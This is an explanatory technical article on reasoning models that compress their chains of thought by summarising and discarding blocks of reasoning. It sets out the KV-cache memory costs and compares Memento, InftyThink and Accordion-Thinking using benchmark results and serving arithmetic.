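# Reasoning Models That Summarise Their Own Chain of Thought

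## Why long chains of thought are expensive

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This has greatly improved results on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, but the chains are long. *EpiKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) notes that one mathematics problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained models to shorten the chain while writing it, by summarising each stretch of reasoning and continuing without the original text. The groups hoped to cut the costs that come from the way a language model produces text.

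### Attention and the KV cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including both the user's question and the model's own output so far. The tokens in a chain of thought work the same way. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that while the memory problem usually comes from a long prompt, here a short but difficult question leads to a much longer output, so most of the text in memory is the model's own.

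Attention connects a new token with the earlier ones. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token up to that point, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values, so tokens with higher scores contribute more to the result. In symbols this is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query or key. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads. The context window is the largest number of tokens, question and output together, that the model can handle.

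The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, because a token attends only to what came before it. The simplest program would still recompute them at every step. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that the attention work needed to generate n tokens this way grows with n³. If the program saves the keys and values, the work grows with n² instead. Practical systems therefore keep them in a KV cache, adding one entry per layer and head for each new token. They can discard the queries, since no later token needs them.

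### The size of the cache

For each token the cache holds one key and one value (hence the factor of 2) in every layer and for every KV head, and each of these contains as many numbers as the head dimension. The size in bytes is therefore:

**tokens × 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 8 KV heads according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *CompKV* (2026) gives its head dimension as 128. At the usual 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so each token's keys and values take 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, and those for a chain of 32,000 tokens take about 4.7 GB. The model's weights take 16.38 GB according to Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), so four such chains need more memory than the weights.

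Qwen3-8B's cache is already smaller than it could be, because its 32 query heads share only 8 sets of keys and values, with four heads to a set. Without sharing, the same chain would take about 19 GB. An older model, Llama 2-13B, has no sharing, and How To Scale Your Model puts its cache at 6.7 GB for just 8,192 tokens. Layers, heads and precision are fixed before the model runs, so the number of tokens is the only factor in the formula that grows as it works.

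Ordinary reasoning also gives the model no way to reduce that number. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32,000-token chain as a flat stream in which every past token stays in context and uses the same resources. A failed algebraic attempt that the model abandoned long ago takes up as much room per token as the result the answer depends on.

### Fewer requests on each GPU

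A cache of a few gigabytes can be a problem even on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, because a GPU usually serves many requests at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory, so it is more efficient for one reading to serve many requests. The requests share the weights, but each needs its own cache, and the caches have to sit in the GPU's fast memory, which is far smaller than a computer's ordinary memory. When the fast memory fills up, the server has to drop some requests, discard their caches and compute them again later, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

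Verma loaded Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger relative of the model above, onto one 80 GB H100 GPU and let the serving software use 85% of the memory. The software reported room for 245,088 tokens of cache. Dividing that figure by the length of a request gives the number of equally long requests that fit:

| Tokens in each request | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 119 |
| 8,192 | 29 |
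| 16,384 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

Verma calculated the figures in the right-hand column rather than running a load test at each boundary. Kolawole and Smith similarly project that an 80 GB card running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can handle 14 requests of 32,768 tokens, since the smaller model leaves more space for caches. Measurements from running systems also show that fewer requests fit as outputs get longer. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) reports that the largest workable batch on a 24 GB consumer GPU fell from 4 requests to 2 when output length rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, also run short of memory. In the tests of *TripleKV* (2026), a GPU with 32 GiB free for caches ran only 4 to 9 requests at a time however many agents were waiting, and 20 agents together would have needed 127 GiB.

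Long chains slow down the requests that do fit as well. At each step the chip reads every cache in the batch in addition to the weights. With eight Qwen3-8B chains of 32,000 tokens, that comes to about 38 GB of cache on top of 16 GB of weights, all to produce eight tokens. How To Scale Your Model treats this reading as the floor on the time per step:

**minimum time per step = (batch size × cache per request + weights) ÷ memory bandwidth**

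Throughput depends heavily on the size of the cache. In the chapter's example, Llama 2-13B runs on eight Google chips with a combined 128 GiB of memory. The largest batch in the chapter's table that fits is 16 requests, which gives a theoretical 788 tokens per second. If the cache were a fifth of the size and nothing else changed, a batch of 64 would fit and the theoretical rate would be about 3,757 tokens per second. Real servers are slower than these figures, but a smaller cache would still raise their throughput.

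Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, consider a GPU with an endless queue of requests. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of tokens it generates per second is inversely proportional to the length of the chains. Making the chains four times as long means generating four times as many tokens at a quarter of the speed, so the total time increases sixteenfold.

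### Quadratic attention

The amount of arithmetic in attention also grows with the square of the chain's length, even with a cache. The model compares the thousandth token's query with about a thousand keys, and the 32,000th token's query with about 32,000. A chain of n tokens therefore needs roughly n²/2 comparisons for each query head in each layer, which is about 512 million at 32,000 tokens and over 2 billion at 64,000.

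Attention's quadratic growth matters less for shorter chains, because much of a model's computation lies outside attention and takes the same amount of work for every token, regardless of position. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Aghajohari and colleagues found that this other work dominates below about 32,000 tokens. Beyond that length, attention takes up a growing share of the computation. For chains of a few thousand tokens, memory is therefore a better explanation of the expense than quadratic growth.

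### The end of the context window

More money and hardware can ease both problems. The context window is a different kind of limit, because a chain that reaches the end of it stops, usually before the model has given an answer. The length of the window depends largely on the length of the texts the model saw in training. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, then used techniques that extend the usable length about fourfold, which is why the Qwen3 technical report lists a window of 128K.

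An artificial limit on output has the same effect. In a small-scale example from Verma, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode worked on grade-school arithmetic problems with a cap of 256 tokens. It used all 256 on reasoning every time, so the answer section was always empty.

A larger token budget does not always let a model finish its answer. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on four sets of mathematics problems with budgets of 8K, 16K, 32K, 48K and 64K tokens. The paper recorded the model's accuracy and its completion rate, the share of attempts in which it finished its answer within the budget. Some of the hardest problems remained unfinished even at the largest budgets, and raising the budget from 48K to 64K barely changed the completion rate.

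Kolawole and Smith found something similar with two other small models on graduate-level science questions. They took twelve attempts that had hit a 16,384-token cap and doubled the cap. Eleven reached the new cap, and the twelfth stopped with a wrong answer.

It is less clear why the extra room does not help. Yan and colleagues blame the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poor use of information from the middle of a long text, and say that the model falls into repetitive or unproductive reasoning. That may be right, but their test does not isolate the cause. The model's developers recommend at most 32K tokens of reasoning, as Aghajohari and colleagues note, and its accuracy levels off at about that length. Beyond its intended range, the model could stall for reasons that have little to do with the middle of the text. The difficulty of the problems does not seem to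 be the whole explanation either, since the same model kept gaining accuracy on competition problems past 32K tokens when Aghajohari and colleagues cleared most of its context at intervals. All of these models are small, and the results do not show at what length a larger one would stop benefiting.

### Training methods and tests

Researchers have to teach a model to work with less context, and they mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

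To find out what the change does to accuracy, they usually report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over many attempts at each problem. Four benchmarks recur in this research:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students, with 30 problems a year that have whole-number answers.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from areas such as algebra, geometry and number theory, most of them easier than AIME.
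- GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in the sciences at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, using dated problems so that testers can choose recent ones.

AIME scores need careful interpretation because one problem is worth more than three percentage points. Kolawole and Smith put the uncertainty of a score on 30 problems, with one attempt at each, at about 16 points either way. Averaging over many attempts, as Yan and colleagues do with 32, removes much of the random variation between attempts but not the variation due to the choice of problems.

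Summarised reasoning reduces the number of tokens the model keeps in memory. The model works through a block of detailed reasoning, then writes a short summary of what it will need later. The system discards the block, and the model continues from the summary with most of the memory free for the next block.

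## The loop: reason, summarise, discard

Kontonis and colleagues illustrate the cycle in their system, Memento, with the short competition problem of finding the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b.

At the start, the context contains only the question. The model opens a block with a marker, one of four special tokens added to its vocabulary, and then reasons as usual. Here the reasoning is that in base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first number divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. The model closes the block with a second marker, opens a summary with a third, and writes "Need (b+7) | (9b+7). Derived b+7 | 56", where the vertical bar means "divides". It closes the summary with a fourth marker, and the serving software then immediately deletes the block.

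The second block therefore begins with the question and one line of results. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 must be greater than 16, so b + 7 is 28 or 56 and b is 21 or 49. The model records these two bases in a second summary, the software deletes the second block, and the model adds the bases to get 70.

| Stage | In context at the start | What the model writes | Deleted afterwards |
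|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Question | Conversion to b + 7 and 9b + 7, then the algebra | Nothing yet |
| Summary 1 | Question, block 1 | b + 7 divides 56 | Block 1 |
| Block 2 | Question, summary 1 | Divisors of 56, filtered and checked | Nothing yet |
| Summary 2 | Question, summary 1, block 2 | Bases 21 and 49 are valid | Block 2 |
| Answer | Question, summaries 1 and 2 | 70 | Nothing |

The model writes each summary while the whole block is still visible, so it can copy exact formulas and numbers. Once the block is discarded, the model can no longer see anything the summary left out. If the first summary had recorded only that the model converted both numbers to base 10, the model would have had to repeat the algebra in the second block.

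Real blocks are much longer than these. In Memento's training texts, the average block has about 1,150 tokens and the average summary has 194. In one trace, the Memento version of Qwen3-32B solves a problem about arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The first summary lists 1, 2, 5 and 10 as the possible common differences. The last summary records that the model derived the same four candidates again, using different letters for the variables, and confirmed the final sum of 178. Because the first block had been deleted, the model could check its original working only by redoing it.

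Other systems use different markers and kinds of summary. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) labels each block as a "try" and its summary as an "outcome", which should hold only the block's most important conclusion. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) instead uses a prompt that asks for the same first-person reasoning in fewer words, with no corrections. It also keeps the most recent stretch of the original text in context alongside the summaries, which gives the model some protection against a cut that falls in the middle of a thought.

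### Keeping one summary or all of them

Designers have to decide which summaries the model keeps as it completes more blocks. *InftyThink* (Yan and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of InftyThink+, keeps only the latest one. In each round, the model receives the question and the previous summary, reasons further, and writes a new summary. *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question and every past summary.

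Writing q for the question, r for a block and s for a summary, the context at the start of block k is:

- **with nothing deleted:** [q, r₁, s₁, …, rₖ₋₁, sₖ₋₁]
- **in InftyThink:** [q, sₖ₋₁]
- **in Accordion-Thinking:** [q, s₁, s₂, …, sₖ₋₁]

InftyThink's context stays about the same size however long the reasoning runs, provided the summaries stay short. But if a summary leaves out a fact, later blocks can't see it. In the example above, a second summary that listed only the bases 21 and 49 would drop the condition that b + 7 divides 56. That would not matter if the model then gave its answer, but a third block that checked for missing bases would have to derive the condition again.

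Yan and colleagues tested how much such losses matter. In their normal training data, each summary covers all the reasoning so far, which teaches the model to carry old results forward. They also trained a second version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on summaries that covered only the latest block. It scored 19.48% on AIME 2024, against 26.04% for the normal version, and 29.78% on GPQA-Diamond, against 35.89%. The gap on MATH-500 was smaller, at 77.18% against 79.57%, probably because easier problems need fewer rounds and give the model fewer chances to lose something. Repeated training runs in the same paper differed by only one or two points, so the AIME and GPQA gaps are unlikely to be noise. Even the weaker version did better than the same base model trained on full-context reasoning, which scored 16.04% on AIME 2024.

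Accordion-Thinking avoids this risk because the model never rewrites an old summary. Facts in a summary stay in context until the end, but so do mistakes and results that no longer matter. The context also keeps growing, though more slowly than if the model kept its full reasoning. At Memento's average lengths, a hundred blocks would leave about 19,400 tokens of summaries in place of 115,000 tokens of reasoning, or about a sixth as many.

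The published tests are too short to show what hundreds of rewritings would do to an early result. Yang and colleagues allow at most six steps (a step is a block with its summary), and InftyThink's evaluations stop at ten rounds. The two papers train different models on different texts, so their scores do not show which design is better.

The procedure for Accordion-Thinking, which Yang and colleagues call folding, runs as follows:

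1. Set the context to the question alone, and start an empty record of the response.
2. Let the model generate until it writes the tag that closes a summary or reaches the length limit for one step, which is 6,144 tokens in the main experiments.
3. Add the new text, block and summary together, to the record.
4. If the text contains a complete summary, with both its opening and closing tags, reset the context to the question and all the summaries so far.
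5. If it does not, set the context to the question and the entire record.
6. If the model has ended its reasoning or given a final answer, finish the response. Otherwise return to step 2, up to the maximum number of steps.

The fifth step handles a model that runs out of room before summarising its current block. Deleting the block would lose that work, so the model continues with everything generated so far, including blocks that were folded away earlier. That step therefore saves no memory. The next valid summary folds the context again, and the unsummarised block is then kept only to the extent that this summary covers it.

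The format check is mechanical. A vague summary with both tags in place passes, and the algorithm deletes the block behind it.

InftyThink has a simpler rule for finishing. The model ends the loop by writing a conclusion instead of a summary, and on an easy problem it can do this in the first round without summarising. A cap on the number of rounds prevents endless loops. During reinforcement learning in InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues also end an attempt if its output breaks the expected format, rather than returning to full context.

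### Two ways of deleting a block

InftyThink deletes a block by **rebuilding from text**. When the model finishes a summary, generation stops. The software copies the summary into a new prompt after the question, between tags that mark it as history. The model computes a new KV cache from this prompt and starts again, so the old cache affects the new round only through the words of the summary. Accordion-Thinking's algorithm also rebuilds its context from text, with more summaries in the prompt.

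Memento uses **in-place eviction**, which removes the block's keys and values from the cache without restarting generation and keeps those of the question and the summaries. The software then moves the remaining entries together and frees the space behind them, so the standard attention code can run unmodified on the shorter cache.

The two methods can leave the same words in context but different keys and values in the cache. In every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on what it attended to in the layers below. When Memento writes "b+7 | 56", the tokens attend to the algebra in the first block, and their cache entries keep traces of it after the software deletes the block. A rebuilt cache has no traces of the algebra, because the model computes it from the question and the summaries alone. Kontonis and colleagues found that this difference affects accuracy.

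Rebuilding is easier to implement. Any server that accepts a prompt can do it, but the question and the summary must be processed again in each round, although many servers can reuse the cached question. In-place eviction needs special software because the tokens to remove depend on what the model writes. Kontonis and colleagues knew of no production system that supported this, so they modified vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Their version has to switch off prefix caching, which lets requests with the same opening text share its cache.

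### When to summarise

Cutting the reasoning after a result leaves less for the summary to preserve than cutting in the middle of a calculation, when the summary must include a half-finished step. This suggests letting the model choose where to cut, and most of these systems do, within a maximum block length. Aghajohari and colleagues' Delethink method instead cuts at fixed intervals.

Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches in InftyThink+, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as in their test of larger token budgets. In the first condition, the model chose its own cut points. In the second, the software interrupted it after 5,000 tokens and required a summary. In the third, the software did this after a random number of tokens between 3,000 and 6,000. They ran the comparison after supervised fine-tuning alone and again after reinforcement learning. AMC23 is an easier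 set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Training | Cut points | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | Chosen by the model | 29.48% | 27.92% | 71.64% |
| Before RL | Fixed, 5K tokens | 28.44% | 26.04% | 72.03% |
| Before RL | Random, 3K–6K tokens | 28.54% | 26.25% | 72.58% |
| After RL | Chosen by the model | 50.94% | 35.83% | 85.86% |
| After RL | Fixed, 5K tokens | 48.44% | 33.00% | 84.53% |
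| After RL | Random, 3K–6K tokens | 47.92% | 33.83% | 84.16% |

Before RL, the model's own cut points were one or two points better than arbitrary ones on AIME and slightly worse on AMC23. The model had learned to imitate where its training texts were divided, and those divisions were not much better than random ones. After RL, its own cut points gave the best result on all three test sets, by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

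Yan and colleagues conclude that RL teaches the model when to summarise. That is plausible, but the model had practised only with cut points it chose itself, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliar interruptions. Training another model with RL on fixed cuts would separate the two explanations. In any case, timing accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 20 points over the course of RL when measured with fixed cuts, and by 21 points with cuts chosen by the model.

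No block length is clearly best either. In the original InftyThink, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning divided into pieces of at most 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 38.29%, 43.96% and 39.29% respectively. Yang and colleagues varied the limit on each step for a 4-billion-parameter model and got 24.6% on the same test with about 4,000 tokens, 28.4% with 6,000 and 28.8% with 8,000. They kept the number of steps at six, so the shortest limit also allowed fewer reasoning tokens in total, which may explain much of the drop.

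A model that chooses its own cut points may not choose ones that save memory. When Kontonis and colleagues rewarded Memento only for correct answers, it learned to write fewer and longer blocks. They had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens, at which point the software inserts the end-of-block marker. *ReSum* (2026) trains timing more directly. It compares branching attempts at the same problem, so that RL can favour those that summarise at more useful points and reach better final results.

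### Summarising by prompting alone

A model can also follow a version of this loop without special training. *Simple, Scalable Reasoning via Iterated Summarization* (2025) tested this on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did the reasoning, and an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size wrote the summaries. The reasoning model made five attempts at each problem. Before each new attempt, it received the summaries of all the earlier ones and was told to judge whether the latest approach and answer were correct, and to try something else if not.

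Unlike in InftyThink and Memento, each summary describes a complete attempt, and the model then starts the whole problem again. The method therefore works more like repeated revision than like one long chain divided into blocks.

The study compared several kinds of summary, including some that were just excerpts. The table gives accuracy on the fifth attempt, averaged over four runs.

| What the model received from earlier attempts | Accuracy |
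|---|---|
| Nothing (a single attempt) | 62.9% |
| The first 404 tokens of the reasoning | 55.4% |
| The final answer only | 68.3% |
| The last 404 tokens of the reasoning | 69.6% |
| A plain summary | 70.8% |
| The short solution written after the reasoning | 72.5% |
| A summary emphasising changes of approach | 74.2% |

The best kind of summary, which the study calls a backtracking summary, described where the model had changed its strategy or revised a decision. By the fifth attempt, the model had solved 31.8% of the problems it first got wrong and failed only 0.7% of those it first got right. Its attempts also shortened from about 12,400 tokens to 8,000.

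The order of the top few methods is uncertain, since the standard errors are mostly two points or more. The evidence against keeping the opening of the reasoning is clearer. Those tokens mostly set up the problem, and the model did worse with them than on its first attempt. Keeping only the final answer brought nearly half of the 11.3-point gain, so a good part of the benefit may come from having an answer to check.

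Five attempts also use more compute than one, which makes a majority vote over five independent attempts a fairer comparison. That vote reached 69.2% with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the advantage of backtracking summaries over voting is uncertain.

It is also unclear why describing changes of approach would help. The backtracking summaries described about two changes each, compared with 0.45 in the plain summaries, but the model did not change approach more often in the reasoning that followed. These descriptions may have kept the model from repeating a failed approach.

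Prompting worked less well when Yan and colleagues used it to continue an unfinished chain. They stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model after 4,000 tokens, had a model summarise the text, and asked the first model to continue from the summary. When the reasoning model wrote its own summary, it scored 83.63% on MATH-500 and 26.76% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 85.54% and 34.69% it scored with full-context reasoning. On AIME 2024 it did slightly better than with full context, scoring 26.85% against 24.79%. A version trained on the InftyThink format did better than both methods on all three tests, scoring 88.06% on MATH-500, 35.54% on GPQA-Diamond and 29.38% on AIME 2024.

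With a much larger summariser of 70 billion parameters, the system still did not perform as well as the trained version. This suggests that the reasoning model also has to learn how to continue from a summary. It may need training to write summaries too. In the iterated-summarisation study, the reasoning model often tried to solve the problem when asked to summarise an attempt, so a second model wrote the summaries. A separate summariser also adds a delay to every round, because it has to read the reasoning before it can write.

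## How much memory and computation are saved

A first estimate of what the loop saves assumes a chain of nine blocks of 1,200 tokens, each with a 200-token summary. These round numbers are close to the averages in Memento's training texts. The question is usually short, so the estimate ignores it.

With full-context reasoning, the cache grows to 9 × 1,200 = 10,800 tokens. If the model keeps all its summaries, the cache peaks at 3,000 tokens at the end of the ninth block, when it holds eight old summaries (1,600 tokens), the block itself (1,200) and the new summary (200). If the model keeps only the latest summary, the cache peaks at 1,600 tokens, when it holds the previous summary (200), one block (1,200) and the new summary (200).

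The number of token pairs compared in attention equals the cache size summed over all steps. For the full chain this is about 10,800²/2, or 58.3 million pairs. In the summarised versions, the 1,400 tokens of a block and its summary make 1,400²/2 = 980,000 pairs among themselves. Each old summary still in context adds 1,400 × 200 = 280,000 pairs. If all summaries stay, those 280,000 pairs are added 0 + 1 + … + 8 = 36 times over the nine blocks, and the total is 18.9 million pairs. If only the latest summary stays, they are added 8 times, and the total is 11.1 million.

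| | Full context | All summaries kept | Latest summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,800 | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Peak tokens in cache | 10,800 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| Peak KV for Qwen3-8B | 1.59 GB | 0.44 GB | 0.24 GB |
| Pairs of tokens compared | 58.3 million | 18.9 million | 11.1 million |

For n blocks of ℓ tokens with summaries of m tokens, the same reasoning gives:

- **full context:** peak nℓ, pairs (nℓ)²/2
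- **all summaries kept:** peak ℓ + nm, pairs n(ℓ + m)²/2 + m(ℓ + m)n(n − 1)/2
- **latest summary only:** peak ℓ + 2m, pairs n(ℓ + m)²/2 + m(ℓ + m)(n − 1)

The number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of blocks if the model keeps only the latest summary. If it keeps all of them, the growth is still quadratic, but with these lengths the total approaches a fifth of the full-context figure as the chain gets longer. For InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues estimate computation relative to full context as (ℓ + 2m)²/(nℓ²), which is 0.20 in this example. The table's figure is 0.19 because their formula counts a previous summary in every round, including the first.

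The current block counts towards the peak in both summarised versions because it stays in the cache while the model writes and summarises it. A single long block can therefore set the peak for the whole answer. Yang and colleagues leave the current block out when they give the memory Accordion-Thinking needs as the question plus the past summaries. In the worked example, their expression would give 1,600 tokens, little more than half of the real peak.

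Shorter blocks help only up to a point. Kontonis and colleagues found that Memento's summaries stay about the same length however long the block is, so cutting the same reasoning into more blocks produces more summary text. If the model keeps all its 200-token summaries, the peak number of tokens in memory for 10,800 tokens of reasoning is lowest with blocks of about √(200 × 10,800) ≈ 1,470 tokens. Blocks of 600 tokens would raise the peak to 4,200 tokens, and blocks of 2,700 would raise it to 3,500. A model that keeps only the latest summary does get a lower peak from shorter blocks, but with blocks of 600 tokens it would write a third more text than the full chain.

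### The arithmetic hardly falls

The summaries in the worked example increase the number of tokens written by a sixth, so the computation outside attention also rises by a sixth.

By a common rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, not counting attention. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 billion operations per token, or 160 trillion for a chain of 10,000 tokens. In attention, each query head in each layer does about 512 operations per pair of tokens, half for the score and half for the weighted average. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads in each of its 36 layers, so attention takes about 590,000 operations per pair. A chain of 10,000 tokens has 50 million pairs, so attention takes about 30 trillion operations, or 16% of the total.

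At this length there is little computation to save. In the worked example, the full chain takes about 173 trillion operations outside attention and 34 trillion inside it. Summarising the chain and keeping every summary cuts the operations inside attention to 11 trillion but raises those outside it to 202 trillion, so the total rises slightly, from 207 trillion to 213 trillion.

Rebuilding from text means processing each summary a second time, which adds 1,600 tokens and about 26 trillion operations even if the server reuses everything else. This takes less time than generating 1,600 tokens would, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

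With in-place eviction, the summarised and unsummarised versions need the same amount of arithmetic at about 13,000 tokens of reasoning. At 32,400 tokens, or 27 blocks, the summarised version needs about 18% less. Saving more would require longer chains, or a model that keeps only its latest summary.

### Room for more requests

Summarising mainly saves memory. To write one token for one user, a GPU running Qwen3-8B reads 16.4 GB of weights and, on average over the full chain, 0.8 GB of cache. Summarising cuts the cache to 0.22 GB, which reduces the data read per token by only 3%. Because the summarised chain is a sixth longer, a user with the GPU to themselves would wait about 13% longer for the answer.

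The result is different on a busy server. Suppose a GPU has 40 GB available for caches and reserves enough for every request to reach its peak. It can hold 25 full chains or 90 summarised ones, and either set occupies about 20 GB of cache on average. Each step therefore reads the same amount of cache and takes roughly the same time, but it produces 90 tokens instead of 25, which is 3.6 times the throughput. Because the summarised chains are longer, the number of finished answers rises by a smaller factor, 3.1.

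These figures are theoretical. Real requests start at different times and do not all peak together, so a server can fit more requests of either kind than calculated. The summarised version also needs time to delete blocks or rebuild contexts.

### Measured cache sizes

For each answer, Kontonis and colleagues measured peak KV, which is the largest size the key-value cache reaches, and the area under the curve, which is the sum of the cache's size at every generated token. An answer that holds 1 GB of cache for 10,000 tokens has an area of 10 gigabyte-kilotokens. The area increases with both the length of the answer and the size of the cache, and it is proportional to the number of token pairs compared. In the worked example, the full chain would score 8.6 gigabyte-kilotokens, and the version with all summaries kept would score 2.8.

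The researchers calculated memory use and computation by replaying more than 80,000 finished answers token by token and tracking which tokens the cache would contain. They compared the calculated memory peaks with 12,680 measurements from a running server. The average error was below 0.02 GB, so the calculated figures seem reliable.

They also trained a control version of each model on the same source texts, without blocks or summaries. The table shows averages over eleven mathematics competitions. Microsoft developed Phi-4-reasoning, and the Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo-3-7B-Think.

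| Model | Peak KV, control | Peak KV, Memento | Area, control | Area, Memento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.82 GB | 1.08 GB | 33.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 2.82 GB | 1.48 GB | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 3.48 GB | 1.25 GB | 36.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.51 GB | 1.74 GB | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 3.78 GB | 3.43 GB | 46.0 | 43.6 |

Before RL, peak memory use for the two Qwen models and Phi-4 was 36% to 39% of their controls', compared with the 28% predicted in the worked example. Much of the difference is probably due to blocks varying in length, since the peak depends mostly on the longest block. RL made Qwen3-8B's blocks longer, and its peak afterwards was 52% of the control's.

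The measured savings also depend on whether Memento is compared with the control models or the original ones. The controls often wrote longer answers than the originals, perhaps because they had learned to imitate the long source texts. On GPQA-Diamond, Phi-4's Memento version peaked at 0.80 GB, compared with 2.11 GB for the control and 0.80 GB for the original. Its area was 6.2, larger than the original's 3.7. Similarly, after RL, Memento's version of Qwen3-8B peaked at 1.24 GB on this test and the original at 1.23 GB. Someone already running either original model would have saved no memory on these questions. On the mathematics competitions, the savings are nearly as large against the originals as against the controls.

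Yang and colleagues found reductions in peak length of 51% to 62% on five mathematics tests. They compared models trained with RL on full-context reasoning and models trained with RL on folded reasoning. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B-Base, where the folded model had practised in both modes:

| Test | Peak tokens, full context | Peak tokens, folded |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12,300 | 5,700 |
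| AIME 2025 | 12,900 | 5,400 |
| MATH-500 | 6,900 | 2,700 |
| AMC | 10,300 | 4,100 |
| Minerva | 9,400 | 3,600 |

They also reported total length on two tests outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, the folded 4-billion-parameter model wrote 10,564 tokens per answer, 9% more than the 9,692 with full context, but its peak fell from 9,935 tokens to 3,925. It used an average of 4.5 steps, so a typical step had over 2,300 tokens. The current step, which the stated formula omits, therefore probably made up most of the peak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, total length rose by 3% and the peak fell by 70%.

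### Models that already limit their cache

Olmo-3-7B-Think is the exception in Memento's results. Its peak was only 7% to 15% below the control's on four of the five groups of tests, and 31% below it on LiveCodeBench.

Of Olmo's 32 layers, 24 use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. These layers already discard older keys and values, so removing old blocks frees little or no memory there. Only the other eight layers keep keys and values for the whole text. Kontonis and colleagues attribute the small saving to this. They suggest that the saving was larger on LiveCodeBench because its answers are shorter, so fewer tokens fall outside the window.

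That explanation seems incomplete. Assuming a head dimension of 128, the 24 limited layers take up at most about 1.6 GB of the control's 3.51 GB peak on AIME 2026, so the peak would have fallen by about a third if the cache in the other eight layers had shrunk as much as Qwen3-8B's did. It fell by 9% instead. Olmo may have written some very long blocks or left some without a summary, but the published averages are not detailed enough to tell.

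So little is saved at the peak that the extra text from the summaries can outweigh the benefit. Olmo's area under the curve was 2% larger than the control's on AIME 2026 and 6% larger on GPQA-Diamond.

### When the model writes much more

Savings also vary from problem to problem. Kontonis and colleagues show Qwen3-8B's answers to three AIME 2024 problems that it solved both with and without Memento. In the typical case, Memento deleted blocks six times and peak memory fell from 2.17 GB to 0.77 GB. In the best case, Memento also used fewer tokens, 12,000 instead of 23,000, and peak memory fell from 3.41 GB to 0.82 GB.

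Memento did worse on the third answer, taking 31,000 tokens where the original model solved the problem in about 10,000. Its cache still peaked a little lower, at 1.27 GB against 1.55 GB, and was about 30% smaller on average. But the cache occupied the GPU for three times as many tokens, so the area under its curve was 2.1 times as large.

Judged by peak memory alone, this answer would look like a success. For a server with many requests, the area is a better measure of the load, because memory held by one request is unavailable to the others until it finishes. It is unclear why Memento wrote so much here. It may have had to redo work that a summary left out, as in the arithmetic-sequence problem above, but one trace is not enough to tell how common this is. Averaged over whole tests, Memento's area was well below that of the original Qwen3-8B before RL.

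### Freeing memory on a running server

Hiding a block from the model would not save any memory by itself, because its keys and values would still be in the cache. Memento's extension of vLLM removes them as follows:

1. For each request, the software keeps a record of which blocks are open, which are complete and which are waiting for deletion. It checks every new token for the four markers.
2. When the marker that closes a summary appears, the software schedules the preceding block for deletion.
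3. Before the model computes its next token, the scheduler lists the positions to keep and finds where their keys and values sit in GPU memory.
4. It copies those entries into neighbouring slots, which leaves the unused space together at the end.
5. It returns that space to the pool that all requests share.

The copying is necessary because vLLM allocates memory in fixed-size pages. If the software deleted entries without moving the rest, some pages would remain partly full, and other requests could not use the gaps. A lookup table links each token's place in the original text to its new place in memory. A setting also lets the operator keep the last few blocks visible, which gives the model more detail about recent text but makes the cache larger.

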